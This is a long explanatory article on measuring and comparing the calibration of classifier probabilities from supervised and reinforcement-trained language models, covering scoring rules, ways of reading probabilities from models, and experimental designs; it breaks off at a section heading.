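# Comparing the calibration of classifier probabilities from reinforcement-trained and supervised language models

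## What it means for a classifier's probability to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for an email, or tumour or no tumour for a scan. Most classifiers also return a number between 0 and 1 for each label, which users read as the probability that the label is right. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the labels turn out to be right. Weather forecasters were checking it a century ago, and the question has come up again with large language models, which companies now use to moderate content and code documents. Developers train these models partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and the mix can affect how well calibrated the models' probabilities are.

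Take a moderation classifier that reads a forum message and returns an 80% probability that the message breaks a rule. It has two labels, "breaks a rule" (Y = 1) and "allowed" (Y = 0). Inside the network each label gets a raw score, its logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Logits of 2.4 and 1.0 become 0.80 and 0.20. (A language model has logits for the words that name the labels, though there are other ways to get a probability out of it.)

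That arithmetic does not ensure that predictions given a probability of 0.80 are correct 80% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small, old image classifier with a 110-layer one. The deeper network was more accurate, but the average probability it assigned to its predictions was well above its accuracy, while the two figures nearly matched for the older network.

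The 0.80 is calibrated if, of all the messages that receive it, about 80% do break a rule, and if the same holds for every other value the classifier returns. Writing p̂ for the stated probability:

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

One message is not enough to tell whether a classifier's probabilities are calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of ten predictions at 0.7, seven of them right. The set is perfectly calibrated, although each prediction misses by either 0.3 or 0.7. Even a modest number of cases may not be enough. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. At 53%, the rate of rain makes those forecasts look slightly low, but one rainy day more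 or less would change it by almost seven points.

### The chosen label and all the labels

"Confidence" here means the probability a model gives to the label it chose. A message with a 0.1 probability of breaking a rule gets the label "allowed" with confidence 0.9. Many studies check only whether confidence matches accuracy, which Lane calls top-label calibration and describes as the most common form. Class-wise calibration is stricter and requires the probability of each label to match that label's frequency. The strictest form requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once.

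Silva Filho and colleagues treat these as equivalent when there are only two labels. That is true only if we check calibration separately for each label the classifier chooses, rather than pooling them. Suppose a classifier flags 100 messages with confidence 0.8, and 70 of them break a rule. It passes another 100 with confidence 0.8, and 90 of those are fine. It is right about 160 of the 200 messages, or 80%, so its confidence looks calibrated overall. But 30% of its flags are wrong, so a moderator who acts on them will make more mistakes than the 20% its confidence implies.

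The more labels a classifier has, the more ways it can be calibrated on its top label but wrong about the others. For example, it could give every message 60% "allowed", 30% "spam" and 10% "harassment". If 60% of the messages are allowed and 30% are harassment, its top-label probability is calibrated but its probability for harassment is too low. Top-label calibration is therefore the wrong thing to check when an unlikely label carries the serious consequences.

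### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of cases the classifier labels correctly. Discrimination is how well its scores rank positive cases above negative ones, regardless of their numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

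Neither accuracy nor AUC shows whether a classifier is calibrated. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages on a forum break a rule. The base rate, the share of cases in a population that truly have the label, is then 5%. A classifier that returns 0.05 for every message is calibrated, since 5% of the messages with that score do break a rule. If it labels every message "allowed", it is also 95% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless for finding the 50 messages. Now suppose a classifier returns 0.51 for every message that breaks a rule and 0.49 for every other message. It ranks and labels every message correctly, but its probabilities are badly wrong, because all of the messages at 0.51 break a rule and none of those at 0.49 do.

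Real systems show milder versions of this. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) examined four agencies' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but were the worst of the four at separating flare days from quiet days. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts separated them better but had the worst calibration. In moderation, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, anyone choosing a moderator on calibration alone would have picked OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy), at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Gemma-2-9B had a higher error, 0.168, but missed under 8%.

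### A model and a population together

Calibration is defined over a population of cases, so the claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the population. A change in the base rate alone can make a calibrated model miscalibrated. Suppose the moderation classifier is calibrated on a test set where half the messages break a rule, and is then adopted by a forum where 5% do. Suppose too that rule-breaking messages look the same in both places, as do harmless ones. The classifier still ranks messages in the same order, but its scores no longer match the true frequencies. On the test set, a score of 0.80 meant odds of 4 to 1 that a message broke a rule. On the forum, those odds shrink by a factor of 19, to 4 to 19, so about 17% of messages with that score break a rule.

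Medical researchers routinely find gaps between predicted and observed risk. *Risk prediction models for incident type 2 diabetes in Chinese people* attributes these gaps to differences in how common diabetes is and corrects them by shifting each model's baseline. The shift doesn't change discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who develop diabetes from those who don't.

A classifier's calibration can also change with the kind of case it is given. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models, which are language models that screen the inputs and outputs of other models, on twelve datasets. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Its average error over the seven sets of user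 prompts was 28.5%, which would mislead a buyer whose traffic resembled either of those two datasets. These are older models, but the definition of calibration makes the same spread possible for any model.

### What depends on it

If wrongly removing a message is four times as bad as missing a violation, removal is the better choice only when p, the probability that the message breaks a rule, satisfies p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4, which means p above 0.8. Silva Filho and colleagues give the general formula: the threshold is the loss from a false positive divided by the summed losses from one false positive and one false negative. The formula assumes that p is calibrated. If messages scored at 0.85 break a rule only 60% of the time, removing one causes an average loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units and leaving it up causes 0.6, so each removal leaves the forum one unit worse off on average.

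One can avoid relying on calibration by searching for a threshold that works on labelled data. Bachar, Levi and colleagues do this in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) to decide which cases to refer to human moderators. They train a second model to estimate the chance that the first is right, set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times that of an undetected error, and try thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 to find the one with the lowest cost on held-out cases. This is sensible, but the search has to be repeated whenever the costs or the mix of messages change. With calibrated probabilities, the new threshold can be calculated from the costs. If a review costs a tenth as much as an undetected error, and reviewers catch every error, then review lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*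 (2026) assumes both calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers in its review policies, and advises practitioners to check calibration before they choose thresholds.

Some review policies depend only on how the classifier ranks messages by confidence, not on the exact probabilities. For example, a team that can read half of all messages will send the least confident half to its moderators. In Hu's data, this cut the error rate on the remaining messages from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B, the better calibrated of the two.

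Probabilities can also be added up. If each one is first multiplied by the severity of the harm in question, the total is an expected loss. Without that weighting, the total estimates the number of violations. Rafe and Das (2026) encountered the second use in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, when they coded Texas police crash reports with Jev, a commercial decision model released in September 2026. Jev's probabilities ranked the reports well but overstated how common the coded events were until the researchers corrected them against human labels.

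### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a penalty to each stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the chance is q can do no better, on average, than to report q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. For a stated probability p and an outcome y, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the two standard rules are:

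Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Lower is better for both scores. If a classifier gives a message a 0.80 probability of breaking a rule and the message does break one, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log score is 0.22 (with natural logarithms). If the message is harmless, the scores are 0.64 and 1.61. Some researchers sum the Brier score over both labels, which doubles it, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

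The Brier score is strictly proper because its expected value is lowest only when the forecast p equals the event's true probability q. That expected value is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and only the first term depends on p. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so for any q above 0.5 the best report is 1. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls and so scores 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

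Of the two standard scoring rules, the Brier score is at most 1 for a single prediction, but the log score is infinite if an event happens after being given a probability of zero. The Korean flare forecasts had an infinite average log score for this reason, even though their Brier score was better than Dublin's. Both scores measure discrimination as well as calibration, so a better score does not by itself mean better calibration.

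### How language models are trained, and for what

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The usual loss at each step is the log score of the token that came next. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, notes that the resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

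In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, raising the probability it assigns to those responses. For a classifier, the response can be just the correct label.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses from the fine-tuned model, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting far from a reference model.

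Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests. In classification, the program can check whether the model's label matches the reference label.

A specialised classifier is built to return labels or label probabilities, while a general model is a language model with many uses that someone prompts to classify. Either kind can be trained with or without reinforcement learning. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a small specialised guard on safety labels alone. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents another specialised guard, trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others to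 the same prompt. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) includes three versions of one image guard, trained with SFT only, reinforcement learning only, and both. General models usually go through SFT followed by preference tuning, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), so most chat models have had both kinds of training, and calling one simply "supervised" or "reinforcement-trained" describes only part of its training.

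Readers can easily conflate the two distinctions when interpreting results. On benchmarks with no documented overlap with the guards' training data, Hu found an average calibration error of 0.13 for dedicated guards and 0.205 for general models. This gap may help someone choose between a guard and a chat model. But because the two groups differ in purpose, training data and underlying model, it doesn't show how reinforcement learning affected the probabilities of either.

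## Choosing which number to read as the model's probability

When a language model classifies a forum message, an evaluator could report any of at least six numbers as its probability. These numbers can differ widely for the same message, and some may be well calibrated while others are not. A calibration result therefore means little unless evaluators state which number they tested, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends.

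### Label-token probability without reasoning

The most direct method is to end the prompt where the answer should begin and read the probabilities of the label tokens at that position. *System1-Arena* (2026), for example, tells the model that it is a classifier, lists the options as A to D and requests only the label. For yes/no questions, it adds the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" because they are different tokens.

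The labels rarely add up to 1, since the model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.52, "No" gets 0.08 and all other tokens share 0.40. Renormalising means dividing each label's probability by the total for the labels:

P(yes) = 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.08) = 0.52 / 0.60 = 0.87

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, write the same operation as a softmax over the valid labels alone. With x for the prompt and z(y) for the logit of label y's token:

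P(y | x) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′)), summing over the valid labels y′

The renormalised 0.87 is right only if the missing 0.40 would split between yes and no in the same proportion as the rest. Some of it may belong to other spellings. If lower-case "no" has 0.20, the total for no is 0.28 and P(yes) falls to 0.52/0.80 = 0.65. The 0.40 may also include refusals, the first words of an explanation, or the start of "It depends", a sign of doubt that renormalising discards. P(yes) would be 0.92 if all of the 0.40 eventually led to yes, and 0.52 if all of it led to no. The labels' total probability is therefore worth recording along with the renormalised figure.

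He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate doubt about the answer from doubt about how to phrase it:

P(y | x) = P(y | x, F) × P(F | x)

Here F is the event that the reply opens with a label. In the example, P(F | x) is 0.60 and P(yes | x, F) is 0.87. Llama models without chat training put little probability on the answer letters when the prompt had no worked examples, and adding five largely fixed this. Duan and colleagues instead end the prompt with "The correct answer is (", which makes any continuation other than a letter unlikely.

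Labels that span several tokens take more work. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) gives the example of two banking labels, card_arrived and card_declined, which share a first token, so that token's probability does not distinguish them. Its method arranges the labels in a tree of tokens and runs the model repeatedly to work through the branches. A simpler option is to replace the labels with single letters.

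### Wording, order and temperature

A model may give a label a higher probability because of its name or its place in the list, regardless of the message's content. One remedy described in *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) is to estimate the model's bias toward each label and remove it. Another is to average the probabilities over several layouts of the options. If a message gets a 0.90 probability of being unsafe when "unsafe" is option A and 0.70 when it is option B, the average is 0.80. Each extra layout requires processing the prompt again.

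The rest of the prompt also affects the probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to general-knowledge and science questions and measured their token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.57 to 0.76. These were free-form answers, which leave more room for variation than a choice between two labels, but the result is a good reason to publish the exact prompt.

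Sampling temperature divides the logits before the softmax. If two classes have logits of 2.4 and 1.0, the first has a probability of 0.80 at temperature 1, 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2. Researchers need to know whether the probabilities their software reports include this scaling, or they may attribute the effect of the temperature setting to the model itself.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

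Anyone with a model's weights can read every token's probability, but companies that sell access through an API often return only a few probabilities, or none. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five at most, and only in some configurations. Google stopped providing token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never provided them for its Claude models.

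The probability of a label outside the top five tokens is unknown, but it can't exceed the fifth token's. Suppose "unsafe" has probability 0.90, the fifth token has 0.004, and "safe" is missing. The renormalised probability of "unsafe" then lies between 0.996 and 1. That uncertainty hardly affects a Brier score. But if the message is actually safe, the log score is at least 5.4, and it is infinite if the researcher sets the missing probability to zero.

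### Decision-token probability after reasoning

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) defines confidence for such models as the probability of the decision token given everything before it, including the trace. The paper's experiments suggest that this token mostly repeats a decision already made in the trace. For Qwen3-1.7B, most of the token's probabilities were close to 1.

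The decision token's probability is P(y | x, r), where r is one particular trace. A different trace might have led to a different label. To get the probability of the label given only the message, we weight each possible trace by its own probability:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r), summing over all traces r

Sampling K traces from the model and averaging their decision-token probabilities gives an estimate of the average over all possible traces, which are too many to list. If seven of ten sampled traces end with a 0.99 probability of "unsafe" and three with 0.01, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, although each trace alone gives 0.99 or 0.01.

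*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the question from uncertainty about an answer given its trace. It is reasonable to want the second when a system runs the model once and acts on the result, but answers with 0.99 confidence should then be right 99% of the time. In the example, at least three runs in ten choose the wrong label with 0.99 confidence, whichever label is correct.

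Averaging takes a lot of compute. With ten traces, the standard error of the 0.70 is about 0.14, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 80 traces. Duan and colleagues limited the reasoning to training. They averaged a model's readouts after two traces for each question, then trained the same model to give that average immediately, without reasoning. The 27-billion-parameter version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015, the lowest of the 25 configurations they tested.

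### Verbalised probability

The model can also write its probability as text, which works with any interface. The prompt should request the probability of a named label, such as "unsafe". A general request for confidence gives only the probability of whichever label the model chose, so with three or more labels, the probabilities of the other labels remain undetermined.

The confidence values that models report tend to be high and to fall on a few round numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under a minimal prompt, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a set of film reviews, and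 gave exactly 95% for more than half of them. With so few values, there are few possible thresholds for rejecting low-confidence cases. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of cases gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next available threshold rejected 39.7%.

Their remedy weights each possible digit by its probability. If the model writes "95", the tens digit might have had a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 8, so it contributes 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) = 87 rather than 90. The units digit is calculated the same way. This produced at least 630 different values on each of four datasets, and rejecting 28.1% of the film reviews was enough to reach 98% accuracy. ECE barely changed, though, falling from 0.235 to 0.234. The method also requires token probabilities, which many people who rely on verbalised numbers don't have.

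A verbalised probability reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a Gemma model's internal activations just after its answer. These activations explained 38% of the variance in the model's stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities explained. The extra information could make the stated number better or worse calibrated.

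### Vote frequency

Vote frequency is the share of repeated samples that give a particular label. Like verbalised probability, it requires only the model's text output. In the ten-trace example it would be about 0.70, almost the same as the averaged decision-token probability, because nearly all the probability was on one label in each trace. It is coarse, since four samples allow only multiples of 0.25.

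As the temperature approaches zero, the samples become identical and the frequency of the sampled label goes to 1. A related setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens up to a given total probability. With top-p at 0.7 and the model answering without reasoning, a label with a probability of 0.80 would be the only token left, so every sample would give that label.

Vote frequency measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a model that doesn't recognise a new slur may pass the message ten times out of ten. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests on the four datasets, four votes gave an ECE of 0.296, compared with 0.283 for token probabilities and 0.235 for verbalised probabilities. Random numbers had a lower ECE than all three, at 0.223, even though they could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

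Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested discrimination in three open reasoning models. With eight samples of each mathematics question, vote frequency separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.79, and average stated confidence had an AUC of 0.81. Combining the two signals gave an AUC of 0.84 with only two samples per question. They chose not to measure calibration because neither signal is on a reliable probability scale.

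### The model's probability that its own answer is true

In this method, the model first gives a label, and a second prompt asks whether that label is correct. The probability of "True" is read as the model's probability for the label. If the label was "safe" and "True" gets 0.70, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.30. The second question is also a classification, so it has the same problems of wording and missing probability described above.

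It also relies on the model's ability to judge an answer it has just given. Kim and Kang tested a closely related ability by supplying answers and having models state their confidence in them. The stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones and tended to favour the models' own mistakes.

One can also ask a separate yes/no question about each label and rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that, on one workload, this method gave Jev, a decision model, much better calibrated probabilities than a single question covering all the options.

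### Classification heads

A classification head is a final layer with one output per label. It replaces or sits beside the layer that predicts the next token, and its softmax covers only the labels, so their probabilities sum to one. Building one requires the model's weights and labelled examples, and a new set of labels usually requires more training. *CLSGen* (2026) fine-tunes a model with two heads to provide a classification probability and a written explanation.

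A classification head can still be miscalibrated, as the deeper network in Guo and colleagues' study was. A new head also discards what the original output layer had learned. When Duan and colleagues replaced the rows for the option labels with a new head, accuracy fell by several points.

Some commercial classifiers return probabilities without revealing how they compute them. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that Jev, for instance, gives a probability for every option, rounded to two decimal places.

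### The 2023 comparison of stated and sampled confidence

In 2023, many researchers expected a chat model's token probabilities to be more trustworthy than a probability it wrote down. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested five models trained with RLHF: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The models answered 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

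Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what the paper calls label probability. On the trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for label probability. On the science questions, the figures were closer, at 0.201 and 0.219, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.056. Asking ChatGPT whether its own answer was true did worse than either method on all three datasets. Exceptions to the main finding included Claude 1, whose stated confidence was worse on the science questions, and Llama-2, where the advantage was inconsistent.

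Most of the models in this study did not provide token probabilities, so "label probability" was the share of ten samples that agreed on the most common answer. The study also kept the default top-p of 0.7 for the Claude models, which would tend to increase agreement. It is good evidence that stated confidence could beat a ten-sample vote on open-ended questions. It is weaker evidence about reading label tokens directly, though people often cite it as showing that stated confidence beats token probabilities.

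### Stated confidence in current models

Later comparisons conflict on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that stated confidence is usually less accurate than token probability in models trained with reinforcement learning. Hsiao found that stated confidence overtook token-based scores in the GPT-5 generation, but measured agreement with human ratings of summaries, not calibration. The prompt used to read the token probability may explain some of the conflict. In 8 of Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing that prompt changed which signal was better calibrated.

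The prompt also changes stated confidence. Hsiao had ten models judge whether texts were factually faithful to their sources, then added to the prompt a warning about past overconfidence and a request to argue both sides. Calibration error fell for all ten models, for example from 0.127 to 0.091 for GPT-5.4. The warning accounted for nearly all the improvement.

Recent models can still be very overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence for most answers and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its stated chance of resolving each one averaged 62%, and it resolved about 10%. Predicting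 success on unsolved mathematics is much harder than labelling messages, so this gap is weak evidence of the size of the error in moderation.

Models usually state better calibrated confidence with reasoning than without it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. On trivia, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary chat version, with almost the same accuracy. But these models were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Testing Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, as the paper also does, would be a cleaner test, but the paper prints identical results for Qwen3 with thinking and for QwQ, a separate model, so one set may be a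 copying error.

Duan and colleagues provide a better check on classification and multiple-choice questions. Thinking lowered the ECE of written-out probabilities in all three open models they ran with and without it, for example from 0.170 to 0.101 for Qwen3.8-27B. Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 percentage points and ECE fell by 5 to 8 points, so the models may have been right more often without becoming more cautious.

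Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, had models judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that larger thinking budgets made the models' overconfidence worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that confidence also rose with reasoning depth on questions the models always got wrong. Any increase in confidence on those questions adds to calibration error, so this result doesn't show whether longer reasoning worsens calibration across all questions.

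More recent results are mixed. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that effort did not significantly affect how often models' 95% intervals contained the true value, which was far less than 95% of the time. Extra thinking probably helps most when the model already has the facts it needs to work out the answer. In Lacombe and colleagues' study, letting models search for evidence raised accuracy to 89%, compared with 49% for reasoning alone.

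### Matching the readout to the access and the purpose

| Readout | Access needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Label-token probability | Probabilities for all label tokens | Fast classification in a single pass |
| Decision-token probability, averaged over traces | Token probabilities and repeated runs | Reasoning models, when different traces may reach different labels |
| Verbalised probability | Text only | Closed models, when one call per case is affordable |
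| Vote frequency | Text only, repeated runs | Closed reasoning models, to find unstable labels |
| Probability that its own answer is true | A second call, with token probabilities or repeated runs | Choosing which answers to review |
| Classification head | Weights and labelled examples | High volumes with a fixed set of labels |

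## Setting up a fair comparison between two models

Comparing the calibration of a specialised classifier with that of a chat model can help a company choose a moderation system, but it tells a researcher much less about reinforcement learning. The company will use one system or the other as a whole, so it only needs to know how well each finished product does on the company's own messages.

Suppose we compare a small guard model with a larger chat model. The guard model learned by SFT alone, from messages labelled under its developer's definition of "unsafe". It answers immediately, and its probability comes from a classification head. The chat model learned mostly from general text and went through both SFT and reinforcement learning. It uses the definition in the prompt and reasons before it answers, and its probability comes from a label token. If the guard model is better calibrated,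 the cause could be the architecture, the training data, the label definition, the reasoning, the readout or the training objective.

Testing more closed models doesn't help isolate the effect of later training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that closed models are released without their base models, so outsiders can't separate that effect from other differences between models.

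### Checkpoints from the same starting model

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a researcher needs checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that share a starting point and differ only in how training continued. Open model families such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 come close. Both include a base model, a version after SFT, a version after direct preference optimization (DPO), and a final version. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

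Comparing only a model's first and last checkpoints can mislead. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counted recall failures in the four OLMo-2-7B checkpoints and found 194 per 400 trials in the base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 in the final version. Someone who tested only the base and final models might credit reinforcement learning with an improvement that occurred almost entirely during SFT. Comparing neighbouring stages avoids that mistake, but each stage also introduces new data, so the paper treats its comparisons as observational.

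A stronger design trains two copies of one checkpoint on the same examples, one with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. The supervised copy matters because any further training can change a model's confidence. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), SFT made confidence scores worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones in 112 of 216 combinations of task, model and score, and better in the other 104. The ranking measure, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is random, could drop by as much as 0.29 between consecutive passes through the training data. These results concern ranking, but calibration may well be just as sensitive to when training stops. Researchers should therefore choose the stopping rule in advance and train each version several times with different random seeds.

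The two models need to start from the same checkpoint because reinforcement learning works on answers the model already produces. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) prepared one base model with either SFT or on-policy distillation, using the same teacher model, and then applied the same GRPO procedure. Models prepared with SFT stopped improving by step 100, while those prepared with on-policy distillation were still improving at step 260.

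Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closest to the two-copy design. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO, using the same data for 1,600 steps each, and read the probabilities from all of them in the same way. Average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 in the starting model to 0.135 after GRPO and 0.034 after SFT. Because the starting model had already been through GRPO, the experiment shows that SFT improved the calibration of a reinforcement-trained model far more than further reinforcement learning did, but it can't show what reinforcement learning does to a model that was well calibrated to begin with.

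Matching the number of steps also doesn't quite match the amount of training, because GRPO sampled eight answers to each prompt. No design can match data, computation and accuracy at once, so it is best to match the data and report the other two. A cleaner test would start from a model with no reinforcement learning and save checkpoints during training. If calibration error rose steadily over thousands of steps, a single unrepresentative checkpoint could not explain the rise.

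### A factorial layout

Differences in reasoning or readout can each produce a calibration gap that looks like an effect of training. Yaldiz and colleagues, for example, compared SFT models that answered immediately with GRPO models that reasoned first. On OpenAI's moderation data, their smallest model had an ECE of 3.5% after SFT and 12.2% after GRPO. They also gave GRPO a learning rate five times as high and four times as many passes through the data. The gap is real, but it reflects the combined effect of the training method, the reasoning and these settings.

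A factorial design separates the effects of training method, reasoning and readout by testing every combination. Each model is trained with SFT or reinforcement learning and answers with or without reasoning, and its class probabilities are read from token probabilities or vote frequencies. This gives eight results but requires training only four models, because both readouts can be applied to each model.

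| Comparison | Held fixed | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| SFT against reinforcement learning | Reasoning and readout | Effect of the training method |
| Without reasoning against with reasoning | Training method and readout | Effect of learning and answering with reasoning |
| Token probability against vote frequency | The trained model and its way of answering | Effect of the readout |
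| The training gap with reasoning against the gap without | Readout | Whether the effect of training depends on reasoning |

Suppose ECE without reasoning is 0.04 after SFT and 0.06 after reinforcement learning, and with reasoning it rises to 0.09 and 0.12, respectively. A study that compared only the SFT model without reasoning and the reinforcement-trained model with reasoning would find a gap of 0.08. Comparing all four conditions shows that reinforcement learning accounts for only 0.02 or 0.03 of that gap, and reasoning for the rest.

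Reasoning can worsen calibration even without reinforcement learning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base and instruction-tuned models that answered with a word or phrase, a sentence, or a chain of reasoning. They measured confidence in an answer as the share of 50 samples that gave it. Base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly but underconfident when they reasoned through school mathematics problems. Their most common answer to these problems was almost always right, but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

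The model that learns to reason by SFT is the hardest of the four to build, because its training requires written reasoning to imitate. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, used reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter teacher, so their SFT model was trained on text that their reinforcement-trained model was not. Xie and colleagues instead had the starting model write solutions and kept correct ones. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with this method, whereas training on the dataset's own solutions cut it to 83.1%. But keeping only correct solutions mildly rewards correctness, so this model is a less pure control than one trained on labels alone.

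When a model answers immediately, comparing the two readouts is also a way to check the set-up. At temperature 1, with no other sampling restrictions, vote frequency estimates the renormalised label-token probability, so a difference larger than chance would explain means there is a fault, perhaps a hidden top-p setting. When a model reasons first, the two can differ even if the set-up is correct, because different reasoning traces may favour different labels.

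It also matters when researchers measure confidence. Before any reasoning, the reinforcement-trained model in Li and colleagues' study tended to be more confident on problems it would fail, with an AUC of 0.32. After reasoning, it was the only one of the three newly trained models whose confidence helped to select answers. Voting among its most confident tenth of traces raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The study's confidence score is not a probability, so these results apply only to ranking.

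### Defining the label and drawing the cases

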